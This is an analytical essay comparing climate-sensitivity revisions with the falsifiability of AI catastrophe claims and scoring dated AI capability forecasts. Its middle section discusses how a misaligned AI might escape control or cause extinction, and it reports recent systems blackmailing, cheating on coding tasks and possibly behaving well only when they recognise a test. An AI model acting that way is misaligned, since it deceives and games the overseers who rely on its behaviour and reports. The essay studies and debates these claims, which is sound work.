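Satellites have measured changes in the Earth's energy imbalance (N in the energy equation) since 2001, and the imbalance fluctuates less from year to year than surface temperature does. In 2025 Thorsten Mauritsen, one of the modellers who had tuned the Hamburg model, and colleagues published a comparison of models with these measurements. According to Vrouwenvelder (2025), an editor at the journal that published it, the imbalance was almost double what models had predicted. The likely reason is that the Earth has been reflecting less sunlight than the models predicted, possibly because they misrepresent the effects of aerosols or the pattern of sea temperatures.

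A larger imbalance does not by itself imply a higher climate sensitivity, since a stronger forcing would also increase the imbalance. But the imbalance is the difference between absorbed sunlight and emitted heat, and the changes in each are informative. As the planet warms, melting ice and changing clouds let it absorb more sunlight, while its warmer surface sends more heat to space. In an invented example, the planet in one model absorbs an extra 0.5 watts per square metre and emits no extra heat, while in another it absorbs an extra 1.0 and emits an extra 0.5. Both gain 0.5, but the second is warming faster and has stronger feedbacks.

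CICERO's *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint* describes a 2025 study by Gunnar Myhre and colleagues that compared 37 models with the satellite data in this way. Models with low climate sensitivity showed only small changes in each part and matched the measurements less well than more sensitive models. The comparison is harder to dismiss as a product of tuning, because modellers commonly adjust the total imbalance but are not known to tune the two parts separately.

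Cleaner air also makes the Earth absorb more sunlight, so a model with the right sensitivity could fail the test if its assumed pollution over East Asia fell too slowly. James Hansen has long argued that aerosol cooling and climate sensitivity are both greater than most scientists think. Hansen and Kharecha (2025), in *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, claim more than 99 per cent confidence that sensitivity is well above 3°C, and say the IPCC missed this because it relied too much on models. But high sensitivity combined with strong aerosol cooling is difficult to rule out using past temperatures, so that much confidence is hard to justify.

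### Revising the test itself

Tokarska and colleagues warned in 2020 that natural variability in the Pacific had slowed warming during 1981–2014 and that the observed trend "might therefore slightly underestimate" the effect of greenhouse gases. Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates*, concluded that the underestimate had mattered. Three of the four had worked on the 2020 study and were correcting their own result.

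The researchers estimated internal variability from maps of surface temperature. They used a set of model runs to learn how each year's map was related to the difference between that run's global temperature and the average of all runs of the same model. They then applied this relationship to observed maps and subtracted the estimated variability from the observed record. For 1981–2014, this raised the observed trend by 0.026°C per decade and the estimated transient climate response (TCR) by 0.21°C. Each 0.01°C per decade of error in the trend therefore shifts the TCR by about 0.08°C. Together with the extra years of data up to 2024, the correction implied that the earlier estimates were about 0.3°C too low.

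They also built an emergent constraint from the two parts of the energy imbalance. The table sets their estimates beside the IPCC's.

| Evidence | Period | Best estimate of TCR | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface temperature as measured | 1981–2024 | 1.7°C | 1.2–2.2°C |
| Surface temperature, variability removed | 1981–2024 | 1.8°C | up to 2.3°C |
| Surface temperature, variability removed | 2001–2024 | 2.0°C | up to 2.6°C |
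| Absorbed sunlight and emitted heat, as measured | 2001–2024 | 2.4°C | 1.8–3.0°C |
| IPCC, several kinds of evidence | – | 1.8°C | 1.2–2.4°C |

Gyuleva and colleagues proposed a range of 1.9 to 2.6°C based on these results. The lower end comes from the energy evidence with variability removed, and the upper end comes from temperatures since 2001. They call the range an "informed guess" and say a statistically cautious upper end would be 2.3°C.

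Surface temperatures since 1981 give little reason to depart from the IPCC's best estimate of TCR. Even with variability removed, they imply 1.8°C, which matches that estimate and is almost the same as the 1.81°C that Boardman and colleagues found with data up to 2024. The higher range depends on the energy measurements and on the shorter period since 2001. In a conference summary, Gyuleva and colleagues describe constraints from shorter, more recent trends as "much more uncertain".

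Taking the overlap between two ranges is also a questionable way to combine them, because the overlap can look most precise when the evidence conflicts most. The ranges from measured temperatures since 1981 and from the energy data overlap only between 1.8 and 2.2°C. That is narrower than the proposed range, even though the two sources disagree so much that neither best estimate falls within the other's range.

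The conflict also counts against the models. No model matched both the measured temperature trend for 1981–2024 and the energy trends since 2001. Removing variability did not fix this. When Gyuleva and colleagues used 2001–2024 for both the temperature and energy trends, one family of models matched. They suspect that the models connect temperature and energy wrongly, that the climate's behaviour has changed since 2001, or both.

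Their correction for variability also has a weakness. If the cool eastern Pacific is partly a lasting response to greenhouse gases that the models fail to reproduce, the method may remove part of the real response as noise. Parker worried that adjustments like this can either raise or lower a trend. McKitrick lowered the trend since 1988 by removing the effects of volcanoes and El Niño, whereas this correction raised the trend for 1981–2014. Gyuleva and colleagues did test their method on families of models they had not used to develop it, but they concede that it might behave differently on the real climate.

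Other scientists were interested but reserved. In *The world is on track to warm 25% more*, Aris (2026) quotes Trude Storelvmo of the University of Oslo calling the approach sound. Drew Shindell of Duke University welcomed the removal of variability but was not yet convinced that the energy trends are a good measure of a model's performance. Steven Sherwood, who led the 2020 assessment of climate sensitivity, found the conclusion plausible but said a better answer would need better models. He also expected the recent steep rise in temperature to raise estimates whatever the method. Gyuleva herself said the results needed confirmation from other sources.

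Aris's article is much less careful. It states that the discarded models were right, although the new range still excludes those with a TCR near 3°C. It also raises projected warming under current policies from 2.6 to 3.25°C by adding 25 per cent to the whole figure. But about 1.4°C of that warming has already happened and been measured, so a higher TCR cannot change it. Adding 25 per cent to the remaining 1.2°C gives a total of roughly 2.9°C.

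Gyuleva and colleagues' revision predicts something new, as Lakatos required. If they are right, temperatures should keep rising faster than the IPCC's central projections for the same emissions, and they say the coming years may "confirm or reject" the shift towards the hotter models. It is too early to call the revision successful, but it shows that climate scientists will reopen a settled range when the data change, even though many of them had publicly defended giving the hot models less weight.

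### Whether warming has accelerated

A faster recent trend would support the higher estimates, but scientists disagree about how clearly the data show one. In *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly*, published in March 2026, Grant Foster and Stefan Rahmstorf subtracted the estimated effects of El Niño, volcanoes and the sun from global temperature and found a statistically significant acceleration with three different methods. Their similar 2011 study had found no acceleration.

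In *How robust is our accelerometer?*, Lenssen (2026) considers the methods generally sound but notes that the unadjusted temperatures show no detectable acceleration. The result therefore depends on how well Foster and Rahmstorf removed the natural influences, and their statistical tests ignored the uncertainty in that step. Scientists who explained the slowdown by subtracting natural influences have little reason to object when the same procedure shows faster warming, but they should be equally wary of the procedure in both cases.

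Acceleration would not contradict the models either. Lenssen found that in CMIP6 models with a TCR between 1.4 and 2.2°C, the average warming trend rose from 0.18°C per decade in 2000–2012 to 0.30°C in 2013–2025. But individual runs varied enough that the trends for the two periods overlapped, so even in the models the change would be hard to detect over 13 years.

News reports said that Foster and Rahmstorf had predicted warming of 1.5°C by 2030. Foster replied to Lenssen that they had said only that this would happen if the past decade's pace continued, and had not tried to explain that pace. He added that the rate had been slightly below 0.2°C per decade for nearly 40 years, but that he knew of nobody who still put it that low. Estimates he had seen ranged from 0.24 to 0.30°C per decade.

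The cause matters more for projections than the exact rate, because extra warming from falling pollution should fade once the air is clean, whereas a high TCR would keep warming fast for as long as greenhouse gas concentrations keep rising. The 0.05°C that Bernstein attributes to cleaner East Asian air would explain all of the increase if warming has sped up from 0.19 to 0.24°C per decade, but less than half if the rate is now 0.30°C. The next generation of models, CMIP7, will use updated estimates of pollution and may show whether errors in the old estimates distorted the comparison between models and observations. Measurements of absorbed sunlight would help too, but they depend heavily on several satellites that Vrouwenvelder notes are due for retirement.

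## The charge of unfalsifiability against AI risk claims

Climate scientists could revise their estimates of warming in 2026 because their models project every year to 2100, and they could compare the projections for recent years with observations. Critics say that people who warn of catastrophe from artificial intelligence allow no such test. The warnings concern machines that do not exist yet, and the critics say that the people who issue them accept nothing today's machines do as evidence against the warnings.

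### Claims of different strength

The charge fits some claims about AI risk better than others. The weakest claim is that AI systems will become much more capable. The next is that some of them will pursue aims their developers did not intend. A stronger claim is that such systems could escape human control and even cause human extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute go further in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, arguing that an AI far more capable than humans would kill everyone if it were built with anything like present methods. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that people would die as a side effect of very smart machines rearranging the world for their own purposes.

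The first two claims are testable. Anyone can track what AI systems can do from year to year, and researchers can look for unintended aims in existing systems. The third claim is hard to refute because of the word "could". A century without disaster would not contradict it, just as a house that never burned down might still have been a fire hazard. Yudkowsky and Soares's claim, by contrast, has a potential falsifier in Popper's sense, since it would be false if somebody built such an AI and people survived. But if the claim is true, nobody would survive the test to learn the result.

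Confirming the weaker claims supports the stronger ones only a little. Suppose you give the first claim a probability of 90 per cent, the second 50 per cent if the first is true, and catastrophe 20 per cent if both are true:

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.09

If AI then becomes as capable as predicted, the first figure rises to 1, but the total rises only from 9 to 10 per cent. The book's reviewer in Lawfare sees the real uncertainty elsewhere, in three open questions: how hard it is to align an AI (make it pursue the aims we want), whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The reviewer doubts that Yudkowsky and Soares have settled any of them.

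### "Unfalsifiable stories of doom"

The charge gets its name from *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay by Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025). They have a stake in the answer because they founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI. They call Yudkowsky and Soares's argument "functionally unfalsifiable" unless it comes with a theory that makes testable predictions about the weaker systems that precede superintelligence. They do not expect the two to produce a hostile superintelligence as evidence.

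The book's main argument compares training an AI with evolution. Natural selection favoured humans who left descendants, but it would have been hard to predict from this that they would enjoy ice cream. Yudkowsky and Soares think it is just as hard to predict what an AI will want by looking at what its developers train it to do. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution shapes behaviour only through the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life, whereas gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, adjusts every connection in the network directly. They prefer to compare training with upbringing, because a child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will predictably condemn it too. A reader of their essay objected that developers adjust all those connections with one simple rule, short enough to fit in a genome, and so have much less fine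 control than the essay implies. Experiments on existing systems can help settle this dispute, so at least one premise of the doom argument is testable.

The essay's next complaint concerns everyday use, in which millions of people rarely, if ever, catch an AI system plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that friendly talk reveals little about a system's aims, because developers trained the system to talk that way. Barnett and colleagues compare this reasoning to suspecting that a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office plans to poison everybody. Many motives could explain the cookies, they argue, but the sinister ones are implausible without specific evidence.

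The example is persuasive because we know from experience that very few colleagues are poisoners. We have no similar experience with machines much more capable than people. Anyone who applies the example to AI therefore assumes the low starting probability that is in dispute.

Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of misbehaviour by recent systems, including blackmail and cheating on coding tasks, as what their theory predicts. If seeing misbehaviour makes the theory more probable, not seeing it must make the theory less probable, though not necessarily by the same amount. Suppose a certain kind of misbehaviour has a 10 per cent chance of appearing if the theory is true and a 2 per cent chance if it is false. Seeing it would raise a credence of 50 per cent to 83 per cent, while not seeing it would lower the credence only to 48 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore consistently treat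 good behaviour as weak evidence against their theory, but they need to say beforehand what misbehaviour they expect and how often.

They did not, according to the essay. Their arguments are older than today's chatbots, and they did not foresee language models or predict that such capable systems would be easy to make friendly. When the evidence arrived, they said their theory had been compatible with it all along. The essay leaves open whether they reinterpreted their old claims or whether those claims had always been too vague to fail. Popper accused Marxists of the first fault and psychoanalysts of the second. The essay also argues that the six kinds of misbehaviour look human, whereas the theory predicts alien motives. If that is right, the theory has made a prediction and the evidence so far counts against it, which is a different complaint from unfalsifiability.

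### Replies to the essay

Yudkowsky and Soares do not appear to have answered the essay directly. S.K., a contributor to the forum LessWrong, replied point by point in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*. S.K. argues that no existing AI could take over the world or survive without people, so it is no surprise that none has seriously tried.

This is a fair reply, and it implies a falsifiable prediction that attempts will become more common as systems get closer to being able to succeed. But S.K. adds that leading systems probably know when researchers are testing them, which would explain away good behaviour in a test. Under Popper's rule, that explanation is acceptable only if researchers can check it separately, for example by looking for signs that a system recognised the test.

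S.K. cites one chatbot's unexplained obsession with spirals as an example of AI misbehaviour with an alien motive, but also argues that human motives would not be reassuring, because an AI with human drives might be as hard to keep safe as it was to keep Germans from embracing Nazism. The second point is convincing, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because misbehaviour of either kind now supports it.

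They also disagree about whether people will get a chance to correct their mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers can test their ideas only on AI too weak to kill everyone, and that those ideas must then work the first time on AI that is strong enough to do so. Barnett and colleagues expect many stages in between. They argue that an AI as powerful as Microsoft, which is hard to shut down but cannot conquer the world, would give developers time to notice and fix faults. S.K. answers with *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario in which a company improves its AI step by step but overlooks one generation's misalignment because nobody can read the system's reasoning. The scenario illustrates how people could miss a fault despite gradual progress, but as fiction it is not evidence that they will.

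### Probabilities nobody can score

Other critics object to the probabilities that forecasters assign to extinction by AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor examine how a forecaster could justify such a probability. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but extinction by AI has no such reference class. A forecaster can also use a theory. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can model how frequency depends on size, so they can estimate how often an asteroid large enough to threaten humanity will strike. Nobody has a comparable theory for AI.

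That leaves judgement, and judgements differ widely. In a forecasting tournament in 2022, AI experts gave a median probability of 3 per cent to extinction from AI by 2100, and a quarter of them gave 12 per cent or more. The median among "superforecasters", generalists with strong forecasting records, was 0.38 per cent. Participants gave these estimates after months of trying to persuade one another.

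Past accuracy cannot show which group to trust, because ordinary scoring barely detects errors about rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1 per cent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the two forecast different events, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95 per cent sure that the first would score better under one common scoring rule. If they forecast the same events, a rough calculation gives about 100,000, which is still impractically many.

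The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts AI risk claims with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant who calculated from parish records in 1662 that about 36 in every 100 children died before their sixth birthday. Anyone with the same records could check his calculation.

These objections count against low estimates as well as high ones, since someone who puts the risk at one in a million has no reference class either. Narayanan and Kapoor give reasons to suspect that the estimates are too high. For example, people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers. But Narayanan and Kapoor cannot say how large the bias is. They are right that a government should not restrict people's freedom based on a figure like 3 per cent that nobody can justify. But a government that does nothing is also relying on a guess, which is that the risk is small.

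Critics also think that little evidence could change anyone's estimate. *Conditional Trees*, by McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, gives some reason to doubt this. They interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and produced 75 forecasting questions whose answers would significantly change the participants' views of AI risk. That is close to what Pielke asked of climate modellers. Whether people would really change their minds is less certain, because few did during the 2022 tournament, even though the organisers offered money for persuading others.

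### A review of 81 papers

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, looked for the assumptions behind academic papers on existential risk from AI. They searched two databases in September 2024 and found 233 entries. After removing duplicates and papers that did not meet their criteria, they had 81 papers, each read by at least two of the three researchers. They found many bold claims with little support. A considerable share of the papers tied the loss of control to mental states such as consciousness, and one stipulated that an AI would develop motives once it became aware of its "own mortality".

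There is no agreed test for machine consciousness, so a warning that depends on an AI being conscious is very hard to check. This criticism does not apply to the second claim, because an AI could pursue aims its developers did not intend without being conscious.

Bareis and colleagues also write that nobody can prove or disprove these futures, only judge how plausible they are. They adopt this view as part of their method, before analysing the papers, and apply it to weak and strong claims alike. They also left out the blogs and books where, they acknowledge, much of the debate takes place. Their main recommendation is more useful. They want researchers to pay less attention to the worst imaginable outcome and more to the conditions it would require, which researchers can observe now, such as the way companies and governments build AI into society.

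### Whether optimists face the same charge

Defenders of AI risk claims reply that a claim can be hard to check and still be true. Ancient Greek philosophers held that matter consists of atoms, and nobody could test the idea for two thousand years. The defenders also say it is no easier to check the prediction that all will go well.

In Popper's strict sense, a claim can be falsifiable when its denial is not. One black swan refutes "all swans are white", but no number of white swans refutes "some swan somewhere is not white". The defenders are still right about evidence. Someone who expects rapid progress and then catastrophe may predict the same next few years as someone who expects rapid progress and then prosperity. Those years then can't favor either view over the other, although rapid progress would count against the view that AI would stall.

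Evidence that fits two views equally well cannot justify much confidence in either. This is a bigger problem for Yudkowsky and Soares, who are nearly certain of disaster, than for someone who puts the risk at 5 per cent. It is just as big a problem for anyone certain that AI is harmless.

Defenders also reply that we can judge an argument by its premises. A reader of Barnett and colleagues' essay argued that many AI risk arguments have to rely on logic, because the dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. If a person can think of a way for an AI to deceive its trainers, a much more capable system might think of it too. Reasoning like this can justify precautions, but it can justify near certainty only if every premise is very well supported. Climate scientists became confident in warming by testing the steps in the argument separately, in laboratories and with satellites.

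### Predicting the endpoint without the path

Yudkowsky and Soares compare a superintelligence to the chess program Stockfish. In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on their book's website, they point out that we cannot predict Stockfish's moves against us but can easily predict that it will win. Others have defended the same idea by analogy to climate, which scientists can project to 2100 even though nobody can forecast the weather two months ahead.

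This is true of climate because weather fluctuations largely cancel out in a long global average, while a known forcing pushes that average in one direction and the planet's energy balance limits how far it can go. But the same physics gives a projection for 2050, so a climate scientist who confidently projected 2100 but offered no projection for 2050 would deserve suspicion.

Radioactive decay works the same way. An atom with a half-life of one minute will almost certainly decay within an hour, though nobody can say when. The chance that it survives the hour is 1 in 2⁶⁰, or about one in a billion billion. Physicists can also predict that about half of a large sample will decay in the first minute.

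The chess comparison has a different weakness. We expect Stockfish to win because it has a long record of beating people, and because the rules of chess define winning and allow only two sides. No rules fix what an AI will aim for, and there may be many AI systems with different aims, some of them working with people. The comparison supports the claim that a far more capable system would probably achieve its aims, but not the claim that people could not survive if it did.

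An AI risk argument as good as the climate one would need a measurable quantity that plays the role of forcing, and the growth of AI capability is a reasonable candidate. It would also need a constraint that, like the energy balance, leads most paths to the same end. The usual candidate is that almost any aim is easier to achieve with more resources and without human interference, so systems with very different aims would all tend to push people aside. This is plausible, but nobody has measured how strong the tendency is, whereas scientists have estimated the strength of climate feedbacks. If the tendency is real, weaker systems should show some of it, or proponents should explain why they would not.

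People will try to counteract AI risks, so a large part of forecasting those risks is predicting whether developers will notice a fault and correct it. Climate scientists can instead assume a set of human decisions in an emissions scenario and calculate what follows.

### Why some critics trust climate warnings more

Barnett and colleagues liken Yudkowsky and Soares's method to theology, because it involves reasoning at length about ultrapowerful beings that do not exist and ends with a choice between success and total extinction. Other critics argue that climate warnings deserve more trust than AI warnings. Past predictions of the end of the world have all been wrong, so these critics want a reason to treat a new one differently. Climate scientists can cite their old temperature projections, most of which were consistent with what happened. The projections also extend causes that anyone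 can observe, whereas the AI warnings involve a sudden break with history. The critics add that AI researchers have long promised too much. A 1973 report by the British mathematician James Lighthill described widespread disappointment in the field, and Japan's Fifth Generation project, which received $850 million from 1981, ended quietly in 1992.

Some of these reasons are weak. Nobody could look back on a correct prediction of human extinction, so people would see only failed ones in any case. AI disappointed in 1973 and 1992 because it progressed too slowly, which is a poor reason to dismiss warnings now that it is progressing fast. And whether an argument sounds religious has no bearing on whether its premises are true.

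Climate scientists do have the better record, as the critics say, but the critics are comparing claims of different strength. Climate scientists earned that record by projecting global temperature. Nobody has checked a forecast that climate change will cause human extinction, and such a forecast would also need a theory of how societies collapse. It would be fairer to compare projected warming with projected AI capability, and the worst consequences of warming with those of AI.

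## AI forecasts compared with climate projections

For several years, forecasters have published dated, numerical predictions about AI capability. Many of the dates have passed, so anyone can now check these predictions, much as Hausfather and colleagues checked old projections of warming.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and the public with 18 months of actual progress. He included his own forecasts, some from a March 2025 article and some from a forecasting panel he joined that August.

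| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% solved by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI companies | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
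| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | AI researchers: about 2054 | 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it somewhat less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. According to Todd, a good rule would have been to assume that anything they expected within six months would take six to 18 months.

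Hausfather and colleagues selected projections by a fixed rule, whereas Todd chose his own examples. Todd's misses also share a cause, which makes them closer to one failure than to several. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster pace would last. Todd often set his forecasts halfway between the old pace and the new one, but the faster pace continued.

Some people also considered it possible that AI would progress faster than it did. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalled that there had been reasonable arguments that AI might handle eight-hour programming tasks by August 2025. The best model at that time managed tasks less than half that long.

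Many AI forecasts have failed, which answers the charge that claims about AI capability are unfalsifiable. But that record gives us less reason to trust the next forecast than climate scientists can offer for their projections.

### Skill against "no change"

The skill score from the climate comparison, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting no change, can also be used for AI forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a survey in which 421 people predicted how well AI would do by the end of 2025 on five benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems. Three-quarters of them thought there was more than a 10 per cent chance that AI better than humans at every task would lead to an outcome as bad as extinction, so the survey tests people who take the warnings seriously.

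| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.23 |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.96 |

The average is 0.69, which happens to equal the average for the 17 climate projections. But the climate average comes from projections spanning decades, while this one comes from one-year forecasts of five related tests.

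The results also depend heavily on the starting score. OpenAI announced a much stronger model, o3, while people were still answering the survey, and the table uses the scores after that announcement as its starting point. Using the earlier scores instead raises the average to 0.79 and the skill on SWE-bench from 0.23 to 0.73.

Forecasting a benchmark well one year does not guarantee forecasting it well the next. Todd's FrontierMath forecast for 2026 has a skill of only 0.11 against the September result, counting from the same 24 per cent.

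The survey's forecasters did worse on questions that were not about benchmarks. They expected three AI companies' combined annualised revenue to grow from $4.7 billion to $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion, which gives them a skill of 0.44. They also expected the share of Americans naming computers and technology as the country's most important problem to rise from about 0.4 to 2 per cent. It rose to about 0.6 per cent, so their skill was about −4.6, far worse than a forecast of no change.

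### The length of tasks AI can complete

Benchmarks wear out as AI approaches a perfect score. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried to avoid this by measuring the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Researchers give an AI more than a hundred software tasks of different lengths and fit a curve to its successes, which one can write as

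p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here p is the AI's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and k measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The chance is one half when t equals h, so h is called the 50 per cent time horizon. If k were 1, the AI would succeed 80 per cent of the time only on tasks a quarter as long as h. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, and AI usually finishes those it can do several times faster than a person.

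In March 2025 METR reported that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. We can extend that trend and score it as a forecast. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, at 60 minutes. Nine months at the old pace would have raised it to about 146 minutes, but Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes in November 2025. The horizon therefore doubled 2.4 times, while the trend implied 1.3 doublings. Measured in doublings, the forecast's error was 53% smaller than that of a forecast of no change, which is a skill score of 0.53.

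Trend continuation is a harder baseline to beat than "no change", if forecasters can agree on the trend. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisited her January forecast of a 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026. Starting from 320 minutes, a year of growth gives a horizon of 19 hours at the average pace since 2019, 37 hours at the pace since 2023 and 93 hours at the pace since 2024.

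*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means a 50 per cent horizon of 40 hours, Cotra's forecast has a skill of about 0.75 against "no change", again counting in doublings. Its skill is about 0.3 against the slowest trend, about 0.4 against the fastest, and far below zero against the middle one. A forecaster who can choose the baseline afterwards can therefore make the same forecast look skilful or very poor. Cotra had raised her forecast to more than 100 hours in March, but if the horizon was 40 hours, her original forecast was closer.

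These scores are provisional, because METR changed its tasks during the year and considered measurements above 16 hours on the old set unreliable. It had also timed humans on only five of the 31 tasks it thought would take eight hours or more. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Climate models similarly simulate changes in temperature better than absolute temperature.

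The same proportional increase in task length can also mean different increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

A bigger question is what the time horizon implies about ordinary work, since METR's original tasks are self-contained and a computer can mark the answers. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements and included tasks that require judgement (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). When AI models designed new evaluations, METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful.

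Companies have begun to publish figures from their own work, such as OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that OpenAI's agents completed without help 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed 75 per cent of one kind of complex coding task. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such figures with horizons estimated from benchmark scores. At 80 per cent success, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google.

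Some of that gap may exist because the companies' staff assigned some impossible tasks, an objection Naam discusses. Still, a ratio of 33 is too large to ignore. METR's trend is good evidence about progress on well-defined software tasks but much weaker evidence about when AI will replace a researcher.

### A scenario graded by its authors

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) included many numbers in their scenario, *AI 2027*, so that people could check it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own predictions and concluded that AI had progressed at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, or 75 per cent when averaged over individual predictions instead of categories. By August 2026, the estimate in Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* was 70 to 90 per cent.

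The scenario's worst miss was on SWE-bench. It predicted that the best score would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but the actual figure was 74.5 per cent. Its skill relative to a forecast of no change is 1 − 10.5/2.5 = −3.2, so predicting no change would have been more accurate. Progress on coding time horizons was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the forecasters' model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the curve they had published, which contained an error. Lifland and Kokotajlo disclosed both figures. Critics are entitled to judge the forecast by the published curve, because that was the prediction people could see.

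The date in the title is harder to score. In November 2025 the forecasters added a note to the scenario's website saying that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AI as capable as people, and that their median dates were somewhat later. If such AI arrives in 2030, the scenario will have been wrong, but its writers can fairly reply that they never gave 2027 a probability above one half.

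The forecasts faced a harder test in November 2026, when METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, largely because AI was helping. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone had sped up progress 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4 per cent. They said that the model had been wrong, looked for the faulty assumption, and moved their forecasts for an AI that could replace all of a company's human researchers to 2027.

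That is how Popper wanted scientists to treat a failed prediction. But outsiders can't check the evidence behind the revision the way Berkeley Earth checked the temperature record, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted details could help other developers go faster.

### Scaling laws

The closest match in AI to a climate projection is a scaling law, which predicts a model's training error from its size, its data and the computation used. A language model learns by predicting the next word or part of a word, called a token, and its error, or loss, measures how badly it predicts. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind fitted this formula to the results of more than 400 training runs, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

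L = E + A/N⁰·³⁴ + B/D⁰·²⁸

Here N is the number of adjustable parameters in the model and D is the number of tokens it learns from. E is the error that would remain however large both became, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69, A at 406 and B at 411. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives

L ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

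Like a climate projection, a scaling law makes a conditional prediction. It gives the approximate error a model will have if it has N parameters and is trained on D tokens of data. Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed computing budget can use the law to work out the best balance between size and data. The prediction can be tested within months, much sooner than a climate projection for 2100.

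The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a prediction of this kind. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI staff fitted a simpler law, based on computation alone, to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. The law accurately predicted GPT-4's final error on code that the model had not seen. This was a severe test, since a wrong formula would probably have missed when extrapolated that far. However, OpenAI announced the prediction only along with the result.

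Outsiders can test the published formulas too. In 2024 Besiroglu, Erdil and Barnett, who later wrote the "unfalsifiable stories" essay, worked with Josh You to reconstruct Hoffmann's data from a graph. They found that the reported numbers fitted the data poorly.

By 2025 developers were using much more computation for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues found in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) that success on problems kept out of training followed an S-shaped curve as computation increased. They used the first half of a run of 100,000 processor-hours to predict the second half. The level at which the curve flattens depends on the training method, so a developer who changes the method has to estimate that level again.

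In October 2026 Todd judged that ordinary training, reinforcement learning, extra computation when models are used and better supporting software were all still producing gains. But companies rarely reveal how much computation their best models need, so scaling laws are hard to test for those models, where the laws matter most. Lifland and Kokotajlo could only guess that by early 2026 no company had completed a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, released a year earlier.

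### From error to ability to harm

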